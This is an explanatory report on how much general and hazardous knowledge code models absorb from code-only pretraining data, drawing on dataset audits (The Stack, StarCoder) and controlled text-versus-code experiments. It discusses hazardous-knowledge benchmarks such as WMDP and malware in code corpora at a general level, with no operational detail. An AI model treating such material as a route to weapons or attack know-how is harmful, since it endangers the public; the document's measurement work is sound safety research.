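# How much general and harmful knowledge language models pick up from code-only training data

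## What code-only training means and how leaked knowledge is measured

A code language model is a language model trained mainly on source code. Developers use such models to complete lines, write functions and fix bugs. But people also write source code for other people to read. Programmers explain their work in comments, write messages to users, name variables after things in the world, and include tables of data. Training on code therefore exposes a model to some medicine, law and chemistry, and to a good deal about how people treat each other. The question is how much of this the model absorbs, and whether that knowledge could help someone do serious harm.

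Here is a short invented example, part of a script that books operating theatres in a hospital.

```python
# Latex allergy: put the patient first on the day's list,
# before latex dust builds up in the room.

FASTING_HOURS = {"clear_fluids": 2, "light_meal": 6}

WARD_STOCK = [
    ("warfarin", "anticoagulant", "antidote: vitamin K"),
    ("heparin",  "anticoagulant", "antidote: protamine"),
]

def needs_interpreter(patient):
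    """Relatives must not interpret for consent. Book a professional."""
    return patient.language != "English"

def check_booking(patient):
    if "warfarin" in patient.drugs:
        raise BookingError("Stop warfarin 5 days before surgery.")
```

Very little of this concerns computing. A reader learns from the comment at the top (a note to other programmers, which the computer ignores) where patients with a latex allergy go in the queue, and why. The docstring, which is built-in documentation under a function's name, contains a rule about consent. The string literals, which are quoted text that the program uses as it runs, give the names of two drugs, their class, their antidotes and how long before surgery to stop one of them. Even the identifiers, the names that the programmer chose, contain medical information. `FASTING_HOURS` beside a 2 and a 6 is a fair summary of the rules on eating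 and drinking before an anaesthetic.

Deleting the comments would leave most of the medical information in place. The same kind of table can also hold harmful facts, such as lethal doses in a toxicology package or poisons in a game. The file contains little explanation. It includes the instruction to stop warfarin but not the reason, which a model would have to piece together from other files, if it learns it at all.

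Safety researchers care about what models learn from code-only training because no user can talk a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent if the model never learned how. Training only on code would seem to be a simple safeguard, provided that the code doesn't contain dangerous knowledge.

### How a model learns from such a file

The learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts every file into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it but has not yet been trained to hold a conversation or refuse a request.

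This procedure does not separate programming from other knowledge. A model will predict the end of "Stop warfarin 5 days before" more accurately if it has picked up something about surgery. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a code-completion model with 4 billion parameters that the software company JetBrains trained from scratch. The named sources of its 4 trillion training tokens are all code collections except Wikipedia, which the team added so that the model would complete comments and string literals better. General knowledge therefore does help a model predict comments and strings, and JetBrains did not rely on code to supply enough of it.

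### Four meanings of "code-only"

People use the label "code-only" loosely, to mean at least four different things. For example, the abstract of the Mellum paper describes the training data simply as code, although the data also includes Wikipedia.

In the strict sense, a code-only corpus contains only program files, in languages such as Python, C and Java, with their comments and strings intact. The training data for PolyCoder, an open code model from 2022, comes close. In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) list twelve programming languages for it and no markup. Even a corpus this strict contains human language. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained models on common code files from GitHub, the main public host for software projects, and warn that such data "almost certainly contains some natural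 language data". They did not test the effect of removing comments and left that to others.

A looser corpus also includes markup and documentation. Markup languages such as HTML and Markdown format text for people to read, so an HTML file in a software project may be a manual, a blog or a company's home page. HTML and Markdown make up 29% of the first 3.1 terabytes of The Stack, a public collection that many code models train on. Its 2026 training edition spans 713 programming and markup languages, according to *UltraData-Code* (2026). Researchers do not always distinguish markup from code. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) calls one of its models 100% code, although a fifth of that model's data is markup.

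Many developers also include code-adjacent data, the text that people produce around software. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) trained their base model on more than 80 programming languages together with GitHub issues (discussions of faults and requests), commit messages (notes on each change) and notebooks that mix code with prose. Aryabumi and colleagues also count threads from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that covers many subjects besides programming. The category can be so broad that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary web text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists as its largest source of code about 428 billion tokens of web pages, with the tutorials, blog posts and question threads around the code deliberately kept.

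Text-initialised code models began as models of general text and got their programming skill from further training. Examples include Code Llama and CodeGemma, which Petty and colleagues discuss, and Cursor's coding model, Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's starting point as Kimi K2.5, a general model with about a trillion parameters.

Suppose a "code model" correctly names the antidote to warfarin. If it was trained only on program files, it must have learned the fact from something like the hospital script. If its training data included issues and StackExchange, it may have learned the fact from a plain-English explanation there. If the model is text-initialised, it probably learned the answer from the web before its code training began, so the answer isn't evidence of what models learn from code.

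The same is true of models that mix code and web text from the start. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained on GitHub and on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) puts "web and general knowledge" first among the three categories of the model's 10.6 trillion training tokens. Because none of these 2026 coding models learned from code alone, evidence about code-only training has to come mostly from older models and from small ones that researchers built for the purpose.

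Synthetic data complicates even the strict sense. Developers now use language models to rewrite files or turn them into questions and dialogues, and *UltraData-Code* uses one such collection as a baseline. These models can add their own general knowledge to the data they write, so even a corpus made up entirely of program files could contain facts that no programmer wrote.

### In the corpus, in the model, in use

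Leakage occurs when a model learns world knowledge from a corpus that was meant to contain only code. It has three levels, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

The lowest level is presence, which means the material is somewhere in the corpus. Searching the files shows whether it is. The next level is learning, which presence does not guarantee. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) point out in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* that the ordinary training objective does not ensure that a model will learn any particular fact. A drug name that appears in one configuration file out of several million may leave no recoverable trace.

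The highest level is use, where the model can do something with what it has learned. A model can learn something without being able to use it. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of that year, about the order of operations in arithmetic, and it listed the order correctly. But when they gave it (1 + 1) × 2 to complete, it wrote 3. In the hospital case, a model that correctly completes "the antidote to warfarin is" has learned the fact, and a model that spots a dangerous combination in a patient's drug list can use it. Most of the worry about hazardous knowledge concerns use, since building a weapon takes a long sequence of correct steps, but most of the measurements concern learning.

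### Four tests of what a model has learned

The most common measure of broad knowledge is MMLU, a test introduced by Hendrycks and colleagues. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, each with four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. One medical question describes a man whose blood calcium is low after surgeons removed his thyroid and tied off several bleeding vessels on the left side of his neck. The model must pick which of four vessels they damaged. Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5% on the whole test, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts would score about 90%. Scores by subject are more informative than the average, because some subjects are about computing or mathematics and a code model can raise its average through those without knowing any medicine.

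Multiple-choice tests can also understate a model's knowledge. The usual scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and a small model may fail to connect an answer it has learned with the right letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found this in Chinchilla, a family of text models from DeepMind. The 7-billion-parameter version beat chance on MMLU only when the researchers scored the wording of the answers instead of the letters. It also did no better than chance on an artificial test that required matching an option to its letter but no factual knowledge.

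Open-recall tests avoid the problem by offering no options. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered about 95,000 questions from 14 quiz websites, including one about the common name for solid CO2 (dry ice). Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, used real Google search queries, including one about the colour of John Wilkes Booth's hair (jet-black). Both datasets came with documents to search for the answer. Roberts and colleagues removed the documents and made the model answer from its parameters alone, which they compare to a closed-book exam. Guessing scores almost nothing on this kind of test. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher family, reports that the smallest model scored 0.0% on Natural Questions and 0.1% on TriviaQA when the prompt contained no worked examples.

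These tests tend to understate what a model knows, because an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the answer key. When Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers to Natural Questions that had been marked wrong, they found 20 that differed from the key only in phrasing and 20 more where the key had left out acceptable answers. Another 17 questions had no definite answer unless the reader knew the date or the source article.

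A small code model may score very low on a knowledge test because of its size. The smallest Gopher model recalled almost nothing even though it trained largely on text, and GPT-3 models with up to 13 billion parameters scored at chance on MMLU despite training on books and web pages. A small code model should therefore be compared with a text model of the same size and the same amount of training.

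The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer attacks. Later work, such as *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) in its current version, uses a set of 3,668. Random guessing scores 25%. In the sample question, the model must pick which of four mutations often appears in a stretch of the poliovirus genome when the virus adapts to growing in cell culture. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself could spread it. To check that these stand-ins work, the researchers also tested two models on 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release. Both models scored about the same on those as on the public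 ones.

According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores poorly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores well may still be unable to combine what it knows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same reservation about the 408 chemistry questions, and adds that the test does not check whether a model would give a user the information.

A code model's scores on the three parts of WMDP need to be read separately. Some of the cybersecurity questions require the model to interpret source code and assembly language, so a good score partly reflects programming ability. For another experiment, Li and colleagues collected text about cyberattacks from GitHub and text about biology from PubMed, an index of medical research. If the model was trained only on code, its biology and chemistry scores are the better sign of leakage. The *Code World Model Preparedness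 Report* (2026) gives a score of 83.2% on the biology questions for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba. That score doesn't show that code alone teaches a model hazardous biology, because the name "Coder" doesn't mean the model was trained only on code.

### Correcting for guessing

A score of 28% on a four-option test sounds like knowledge of more than a quarter of the material. It is almost all luck. The usual correction is

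corrected score = (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

with everything in percent. It follows from a simple picture in which a model knows the answers to some share of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. The 28% becomes 3 / 75, or 4%. The crowd workers' 34.5% on MMLU becomes 12.7%, the 43.9% that the largest GPT-3 scored becomes about 25%, and Qwen3-Coder's 83.2% becomes 77.6%. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where chance is practically zero, the correction changes nothing.

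The formula is a little too simple. A model that can rule out two options and then guesses will score about 50%, which the formula corrects to 33%, although the model may not know a single answer outright. Small tests also add noise. On a test of 408 chemistry questions, pure guessing scores between about 21% and 29% in 95% of cases, so a code model's score of 28% could be the result of guessing alone. On the 14,079 test questions of MMLU, the same range is less than a point either side of 25%, so a score of 28% would show a small amount of real knowledge.

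## What audits of code datasets have found

A model can learn medicine from code only if the code contains medical information. Several teams have searched the large public code datasets, but usually to check licences, remove passwords, or see which human languages programmers write in. Their counts are a fairly good guide to how much human language a code dataset contains, but a much poorer guide to what that language is about.

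### How much of the data is prose

StarCoder's training data is the best documented. Li and colleagues, who built the model, write that roughly 20% of its training tokens are natural language. They list 7% for GitHub issues, 10% for Markdown, 2% for notebooks and 4% for HTML, which add up to 23%. In their more detailed breakdown, by volume of data, the same four sources make up 22.4%. The base model trained on one trillion tokens, so 200 to 230 billion of them came from these sources.

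Many of those tokens were repeats. *Name of the Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest training set for the successor model, StarCoder 2, has 913 billion distinct tokens and is four times the size of the first StarCoder's. The first set must therefore have had about 230 billion distinct tokens, and the training run went through it a little more than four times. About 50 billion of those distinct tokens were prose, roughly eight times the size of English Wikipedia, which accounts for 6 billion tokens in the StarCoder 2 data. Most of that prose was presumably about software.

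The figure of 50 billion overcounts human language in notebooks, which are partly code, and in HTML files. Li and colleagues kept any HTML file in which visible text made up at least a fifth of the characters, and the rest of such a file can be formatting tags. The figure also leaves out all the human language inside program files. Kocetkov and colleagues extracted the comments and docstrings from 10,000 Python files in The Stack and found that they made up 18% of the volume. If programmers in every other language commented as much as Python programmers do, comments would add another 14 percentage points, and more than a third of StarCoder's data would be human language. That is a guess based on one programming language, and it still leaves out string literals and identifiers.

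The mix of files a model trains on also differs a lot from what programmers upload to GitHub. HTML is the largest language in The Stack, at 746 GB against 486 GB for JavaScript, yet it is under 4% of the StarCoder mix, because the developers removed near-copies and pages that were mostly tags. They cut data files much more heavily. The Stack held 338 GB of JSON, a common format for storing data, even after near-copies were removed. Li and colleagues filtered this down to 5.6 GB and then weighted it as if it were 1 GB, so that the model would learn what the format looks like "without wasting compute resources on memorizing the data". They did not do this for safety, but JSON files are a likely place to find long tables of drugs or chemicals.

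The Stack v2 draws on Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, and is far larger than the first version. Its 32 most popular languages total 6.5 TB without near-copies, up from 0.9 TB. Lozhkov and colleagues again trimmed the data before training. They cut HTML from 2.4 TB to 99 GB but kept 244 GB of the 281 GB of Markdown, because they expected Markdown to contain documentation for code and HTML to contain ordinary web pages. Even after these cuts, the two formats make up 18% of the data from those 32 languages used to train the largest model.

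The developers then added material from outside the code files. The main sources of text were these:

| Source | Billions of tokens | In the smallest model's mix? |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv, a preprint server | 30.3 | No |
| Pull requests (proposed changes, with discussion) | 19.5 | Yes |
| OpenWebMath, mathematical web pages | 14.4 | No |
| GitHub issues | 11.1 | Yes |
| Stack Overflow, programming questions and answers | 10.3 | Yes |
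| English Wikipedia | 6.1 | No |
| Software documentation | 1.6 | Yes |

Wikipedia, the preprints and the mathematical web pages together make up less than 6% of the largest training set. But the 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia are the whole English encyclopedia, and the 15-billion-parameter model trained on its data about four and a half times. If that model can name the antidote to warfarin, it probably learned it from Wikipedia. The 3-billion-parameter model is a better test of leakage because its developers left out all three sources. They reasoned that a small model has little capacity and should be trained on less varied data. Its training data still included issues, Stack Overflow and documentation, so it is code-only in the loose sense at best.

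### Inside the program files

*Data hound* (Buzatu, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined the human language in 3.35 million Java files. The files come from a collection that Katzy, Popescu and colleagues describe in *The Heap* (2025). They built it to test models, not to train them, and chose code whose licences most developers of code models avoid. But they gathered it from GitHub in much the same way as training datasets are gathered, so the human language in it is probably similar to that in training datasets.

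Buzatu used a parser to separate each file's comments, strings and identifiers, and ran language detectors over short overlapping stretches of text. About 57% of the files contained only English. English accounted for 92.4% of single-language comments, followed by Chinese at about 3%. The English figure was also 92.4% for strings, and 97.8% for identifiers. Kocetkov and colleagues got a similar result for Python, where a detector classed 94% of files as English (they give 96% elsewhere in the same paper). Most of what a model learns about the world from comments is therefore in English, and the usual English-language tests are a reasonable way to look for it.

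Galician, which has about 2.4 million native speakers in north-western Spain, ranked third among the languages detected in comments. Buzatu looked at the files and found that many of these comments were not Galician. The detector had misclassified the marker `//$NON-NLS-1$`, which Eclipse, a popular program for writing Java, inserts beside strings that need no translation. The strings it classed as Latin were often full of serial numbers and logging codes. Galician made up 1.1% of comments, so the mistake barely affects the finding that 92% are English. But an error of that size would make a count of anything rare unreliable, and hazardous material is presumably very rare.

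The longest English comment in Buzatu's files has 647,658 characters, about as many as a long novel, though some of it is noise.

A good deal of the language in code is legal boilerplate. *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, a master's thesis by Popescu (2025), covers six public datasets with 514 million files in total. A third of the files, 171 million, open with a comment. In 16 million of these comments, Popescu found the standard wording of strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to publish their own source code. He also found warnings against copying the file in 11 million. Together that is about 16% of the opening comments, assuming that few contain both. The true share of legal text must be higher, because Popescu did not count notices for permissive licences such as MIT and Apache, which allow almost any use. Kocetkov and colleagues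 detected those two licences most often on GitHub.

Popescu also found that 16 million files in The Stack, or 6%, are exact copies of files from strong copyleft projects. The dataset was supposed to contain only permissively licensed code, and its builders selected whole projects by their licences. But programmers copy files from one project into another, and the original label gets lost. Excluding every project tagged "chemistry" would fail in the same way, because chemistry files copied into other projects would stay in the dataset.

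Matskevich and Gordon (2022), in *Preprocessing Source Code Comments for Linguistic Models*, sorted about 2.4 million comments from 840 popular Python projects. They read random samples until they had a list of recurring types, then wrote search patterns to count each type. Duplicates made up 49% of the comments. About 13% contained program code or mathematics, 3% were not in English and just under 3% were copyright notices. An older collection of 1.3 million Python comments had fewer duplicates, at 34%, and almost the same share of code and mathematics. Matskevich and Gordon could find copyright notices by searching for the word "copyright", but they found no pattern that matched licence terms without also matching ordinary comments about licensing.

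A model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. The 840 projects contained 66,118 copyright notices, but only 7,627 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Dataset builders remove near-identical files before training, but this leaves in place a licence notice that appears at the top of thousands of different files. So the most repeated prose in a code model's training data is likely to be the least informative, while a note like the one about latex allergy in the hospital script may appear only once.

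Some files have no prose at all. Around 21% of the Python files that Matskevich and Gordon examined had no comments, which is consistent with Kocetkov and colleagues' finding that 20% of files in The Stack had fewer than 20 characters of natural text. At the other extreme, Matskevich and Gordon reprint a docstring from SageMath, a large mathematics package, that explains how to display a mixed differential form on a two-dimensional manifold and works through an example, as a geometry textbook would. They classified it as "code/math", together with scraps of disused code, because they sorted comments by form and not by subject.

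Answering the safety question requires classifying code by subject, which Katzy and colleagues plan to do for The Heap. They suggest using the programming language as a rough guide for now, with Mathematica indicating mathematics and JavaScript indicating websites. This guide is very rough, since people use Python for many subjects, from chemistry to card games.

### Offensive language

Kocetkov and colleagues warn that comments in The Stack may contain harmful or offensive language that a model could learn, but they give no count. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020), in *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, counted toxic text in developers' conversations rather than in program files. Their definition of toxic text covers insults, threats, personal attacks, flirtation, sexual references and swearing. They used Google's Perspective API,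 a tool that scores text for toxicity. It flagged 3,213 (0.24%) of 1.34 million code-review comments from Android, Chromium OS and LibreOffice, and 1.6% of about 122,000 messages from a chat room for developers of Ethereum, a blockchain platform.

Many of the flags were wrong. Two of the researchers labelled all the flagged review comments by hand, along with 3,320 that the tool had passed. They agreed on 91% of the labels and settled the rest by discussion. They judged about 1,300 comments (20% of the sample) toxic. Even if Perspective had flagged all of these, 59% of its flags would have been wrong. By the same reasoning, at least a quarter of its flags in the chat room were wrong. The tool wrongly flags words such as "kill", "junk" and "dump", which have ordinary technical meanings, and comments in which programmers call their own mistakes stupid. It may also have missed some abuse, so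 the true rate could be above or below 0.24%.

These projects are also not typical, because Sarker and colleagues chose them for the toxic exchanges that earlier research had found there. Still, the result suggests that abuse is a small fraction of professional discussion about code. Such abuse reaches a model mainly through code-adjacent data such as review comments, which are part of the 19.5 billion tokens of pull requests in StarCoder 2's training data. A strict code-only corpus would contain no review comments.

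Social stereotypes are harder to count, because a comment can rely on one without containing any word a search would catch. Kocetkov and colleagues also note that code from GitHub comes with no information about who wrote it, so there is no simple way to check whose views it represents. Li and colleagues tested StarCoder for stereotypes instead of searching its training data.

### Personal data

The most careful count of sensitive material in code covers personal data. Li and colleagues paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark names, email addresses, passwords and similar items in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. The workers marked 22,950 items, an average of nearly two per file.

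That rate does not apply to ordinary code. The team picked 7,100 of the files because automatic tools had detected likely keys, emails or network addresses in them, which gave the team enough of the rarer types to study. Many of the items were harmless. About 29% were names and contact details in licence notices, where authors usually put them on purpose, and another 9% were placeholders such as made-up email addresses.

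The researchers rechecked 300 files themselves to measure the workers' errors. The workers had found 99% of the email addresses, and 97% of the items they marked as email addresses were correct. The two figures were 91% and 86% for passwords, and 53% and 51% for identification numbers. The team dropped identification numbers because the results were so poor. Automatic search did worse on some types. When the team used search patterns from an earlier model's dataset to find secret keys, less than 4% of the matches were correct, because code contains many other long, random-looking strings.

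Names and passwords are not the kind of hazardous knowledge that matters for weapons, and the team masked most of them before training. The exercise is more useful for showing how much work a reliable count takes. Even passwords, which are easy to define, required over a thousand people and a separate check of their work.

### Malware and faulty code

Computer attacks are the one hazardous subject that belongs naturally in a code dataset, because a virus is a program. People publish attack tools on GitHub for research, for teaching and sometimes to cause harm. Kocetkov and colleagues warned that models trained on ransomware or other malicious code could help people with little skill write such code. They removed a few projects that set off a security tool during downloading, but did not scan all of The Stack.

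Lozhkov and colleagues scanned StarCoder 2's training data for malware, including the pull requests, notebooks and issues. They used ClamAV, a free antivirus program, with an extra set of malware signatures, and left out the signatures most prone to false alarms. They removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%.

This figure measures known malware, not knowledge about computer attacks. A signature is a fingerprint of an already identified sample, so the scan misses new or rewritten programs. It may also flag harmless files, such as a researcher's notes that quote a known sample. More importantly, it isn't designed to flag tools that security professionals use openly or tutorials on breaking into web servers, so removing the 59,442 files leaves nearly all of that material in the dataset.

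Faulty code is much more common than malicious code. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, compared 583 million files in The Stack v2 with World of Code, a research archive that records the history of nearly all public software projects. They found newer versions of 17% of the files, and 17% of those newer versions fixed a bug. Even the smaller, cleaned edition of the dataset contained files with 6,947 publicly catalogued security flaws. The researchers counted a file as faulty if the programmer's note on a later change contained words that suggest a fix. Vague or misleading notes will cause this method to miss some faulty files and count some sound ones as faulty.

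A model trained on these files may learn to write insecure code, but that is different from learning how to attack a computer, since the flaws in the files aren't labeled. A model can learn much more from a commit message that explains what an attacker could have done and how the new version prevents it. Commits make up about 4% of StarCoder's training data.

### Medicine, chemistry, biology and violence

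None of these audits sorts files by subject, so none gives a figure for medical, chemical, biological or violent content. They do show where such material could appear, how much of it would remain after cleaning, and why it is hard to count.

The filters used for StarCoder and StarCoder 2 would have removed most large reference tables stored as JSON. For example, a full list of the standard diagnosis codes that hospitals and insurers use has tens of thousands of entries. For StarCoder, Li and colleagues dropped every JSON file longer than 5,000 characters, which is room for perhaps a hundred entries. For StarCoder 2, Lozhkov and colleagues dropped JSON files of more than 512 lines. Reference tables can also appear in scripts written in SQL, the standard language for databases, which often create a table and then fill it with rows of data. StarCoder's developers kept 11 of their 12 GB of SQL,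 so a list of medicines that they would have removed as JSON could have stayed in as SQL.

The cleaning does not remove shorter facts inside programs. A calculator for kidney function has to contain the correct formula, and it usually has a comment citing the source. Biopython, a popular library for working with DNA and protein sequences, includes the tables that translate DNA into amino acids. Chemistry libraries contain the properties of the elements and rules for recognising groups of atoms. This knowledge is often more exact than an encyclopedia article, but it is mostly textbook knowledge. Software for chemists calculates with molecules and seldom needs to include instructions for making them in a laboratory or for dealing with a failed reaction. Scripts that control laboratory robots may be an exception.

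Notebooks probably contain more knowledge of the world than ordinary programs do, because people use them to analyse data about particular subjects. StarCoder 2's data includes 580,000 notebooks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. To give the model more context, Lozhkov and colleagues added the title and description of the dataset being analysed to 42% of the notebooks. For 8.6% they also added details of the data itself, including the column names and four sample rows. A notebook on heart disease could therefore come with a paragraph about the patients, a list of the measurements doctors took and the results for four people. The Kaggle notebooks total only 1.7 billion tokens, but they contain far more facts per token than the code for a typical web server or login page.

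R, a language that statisticians and biologists favour, is another possible source. StarCoder's training data had about 39,000 R files, and StarCoder 2's had 4.3 million. File counts for other popular languages grew far less, so the first dataset probably missed most of the R code on GitHub. StarCoder may therefore have been trained on less biology than a newer model that used the same kinds of source.

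Most violence in game code is arithmetic, such as subtracting a sword's damage value of 12 from an opponent's health. This teaches a model nothing about how to hurt anyone. The descriptions and dialogue are more vivid, and are stored in string literals or separate data files. Cleaning will leave short passages inside the program but will probably remove a long script in a data file. This fiction could teach a model how people talk about violence, but game designers care about balance and drama, so the poisons and explosives they describe need not work in real life.

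Counting any of this automatically would be difficult, for the same reason that Perspective misjudged so many code reviews. Programmers "kill" processes, "execute" commands and "abort" jobs, so a search for violent words would return a lot of routine system software. A search for biology terms would be even less reliable. "Virus", "host", "vector", "library", "sequence", "mutation" and "injection" all have everyday meanings in computing, and "culture" appears in `CultureInfo`, a standard component of Microsoft's programming tools that handles date formats and currencies.

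If hazardous biology were as common in code as the malware that Lozhkov and colleagues detected, at one file in 11,000, StarCoder's training set of 306 million files would include about 28,000 hazardous biology files. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files would produce about 3 million false alarms, more than a hundred for every real case. Reading files by hand avoids the false alarms, but a sample of 12,000, the number that StarCoder's crowd workers labelled, would be expected to contain only about one hazardous file. A team would have to read about 33,000 files to be 95% sure of seeing at least one.

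StarCoder's developers had eighteen volunteers look through 50 to 100 files for each of 300 file types. But the volunteers were checking that the files looked like normal code written by humans, and a sample that small would almost certainly have missed anything so rare.

### Why presence is not learning

Code models memorise training data and often repeat it word for word, as Al-Kaswan and Izadi point out in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023). But searching the dataset can't show which parts the models retain.

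An accident during the work on The Stack illustrates the gap. Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models, with 350 million parameters, on Python files from their dataset. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. They later found that 292 of the training files contained the text of HumanEval problems. After they removed those files and retrained, the score fell from 37.0% to 36.0%. When they did the same with a larger dataset that included code under all licences, the score rose from 44.0% to 45.5%.

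An audit would have correctly flagged the test questions in the data, but their presence made almost no difference to what the models could do. Kocetkov and colleagues suggest that this is because small models are unlikely to memorise their training data and because few files were contaminated. Another possible reason is that reworded copies of the problems remained, since the team removed only exact matches. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect the effect to stay small with a larger model, or with a fact that appears in thousands of files. The only way to find out what a model learns from a given kind of data is to train models with and without it and compare them.

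## Controlled experiments that vary the share of code in pretraining

To find out what a model learns from code, a researcher has to start with random parameters, so that any facts the model can reproduce after pretraining came from the training data. Text-initialised code models are unsuitable because they already contain facts from the web.

Comparing two released models that saw different amounts of code doesn't isolate the effect of code if one model also had more training. Petty and colleagues point out that Meta made Code Llama by training its general model Llama 2 further on code, so Code Llama has had both more code and more training overall. They similarly criticise an earlier study that compared a model trained with code on about 42 billion tokens to models trained without code on about 26.5 billion. If the first model did better, the cause could be the code or the roughly 15 billion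 extra tokens.

In a controlled experiment, researchers train several models of the same size from scratch on the same amount of data, varying only the share that is code. Each mixture requires a full pretraining run, which is expensive, so few teams have done these experiments and their models are small.

### From all text to all code

Aryabumi and colleagues released the most complete study of this kind in August 2024 and published it at a conference the next year. They trained six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each. Code made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data, and text made up the rest. The text came from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, books, research papers and Wikipedia articles. The team removed its GitHub and StackExchange sections so that the text-only model would see as little code as possible.

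The researchers measured world knowledge by averaging the scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Compared with the text-only model, the score was 3.4% lower with 25% code, 31% lower with 75% code and 86% lower with code alone. They attributed the last result to the code not containing the necessary facts. Code affected language reasoning much less. The reasoning score was slightly higher with 25% code than with none, and 18.3% lower with code alone.

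The percentages for knowledge are relative falls from a low score. A text-only model of the same size that the team trained for longer answered only 9.5% of the questions correctly, so a relative fall of 3.4% is about a third of a percentage point. The researchers describe one model for each mixture, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The falls of 31% and 86% are too large to be explained by chance.

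The model trained on 75% code scored only 31% lower than the text-only model, though it read a quarter as much text (50 billion tokens). Knowledge falls slowly as code replaces most of the text, then drops sharply as the last of the text is removed. A high share of code is therefore not enough to keep a model ignorant. A model trained on three-quarters code still learns most of what a text-only model does, at least if the remaining quarter is ordinary web text.

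Aryabumi and colleagues also give absolute scores for a set of related runs at the same model size:

| Training data | Text (billion tokens) | Code (billion tokens) | World knowledge (%) | Language reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 | 0 | 9.5 | 49.0 |
| Half text, half code | 200 | 200 | 8.1 | 51.8 |
| Half text, half code, shorter run | 100 | 100 | 7.4 | 52.0 |
| Code only | 0 | 200 | 1.5 | 44.7 |
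| Code first, then mostly text | 180 | 220 | 9.5 | 53.3 |
| Half and half first, then mostly text | 280 | 120 | 9.9 | 53.0 |

The code-only model scored 1.5% on world knowledge and the text-only model 9.5%, but the text-only model trained on twice as many tokens. The shorter run on half code and half text is a fairer comparison with the code-only run, because both used 200 billion tokens. Replacing half of the code with text raised the score to 7.4%, about five times the code-only score.

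The table does not fully agree with the six-model experiment. A fall from 9.5 to 1.5 is 84%, close to the 86% the team reports there. But the fall in reasoning from 49.0 to 44.7 is 9%, about half of the 18.3% in the other experiment. The two sets of figures probably come from different runs, and it is safer to treat all of these percentages as approximate.

Training on code alone hurts reasoning less than knowledge, but the gap is narrower than the raw scores suggest, partly because guessing earns more on the reasoning tests. A model that knows none of the answers scores about zero on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Nearly all of the eleven reasoning tests are multiple-choice, many with only two options, so blind guessing would average between 35% and 40%. Measured from that baseline, the drop in the reasoning score from 49.0 with text only to 44.7 with code only is a loss of a third or more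 of the text-only model's advantage over guessing.

A score of 1.5% is about one correct answer in 67. Some of those answers may be real leakage, because a fifth of the code-only model's data was markup, and more than half of the markup files were Markdown. Some may also be lucky guesses, since a model that answers every question with a common name or number will sometimes be right. The researchers do not say which questions the code-only model got right. They also dropped any code file with more than 1,000 decimal numbers, which would exclude many scientific tables.

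### How code can raise a knowledge score without supplying facts

The abstract of the same paper reports that adding code improved world knowledge by up to 4.2%, which looks like the opposite result. That figure is the relative increase from 9.5% in the first row of the table to 9.9% in the last. The model in the last row was trained on 280 billion tokens of text, so it could have learned its facts from them.

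The model that trained on code first scored 1.5% after 200 billion tokens of code and 9.5% after another 200 billion tokens, nine-tenths of them text. It therefore gained nearly all of its measured knowledge while training mostly on text. But it needed only 180 billion tokens of text to match a text-only model trained on 400 billion. Either the text-only model was gaining little from the extra text by then, or the code had prepared the other model to learn faster, or both.

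Newer work shows that this kind of preparation doesn't require any facts. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), small models trained first on abstract data from simple procedures such as sorting, then on either WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or Java code without documentation. A small amount of abstract data was enough to make the models better at predicting both kinds of material, though sorting data helped only with the Wikipedia articles. A sorted list contains no history or medicine, so the models must have gained some general skill from it. Code may well have the same effect, so a small rise in a knowledge score after training on code and text is weak evidence that the code contained the answers.

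The same caution applies to another experiment by Aryabumi and colleagues, which compared different kinds of code-only data. When they replaced 20% of the program files with markup, the model's language reasoning improved by 2.8%. When they replaced 15% with code-adjacent data (equal parts GitHub issues, StackExchange threads and notebooks), it improved by 6.3%. The models became worse at programming, by 15.7% and 9.4% respectively.

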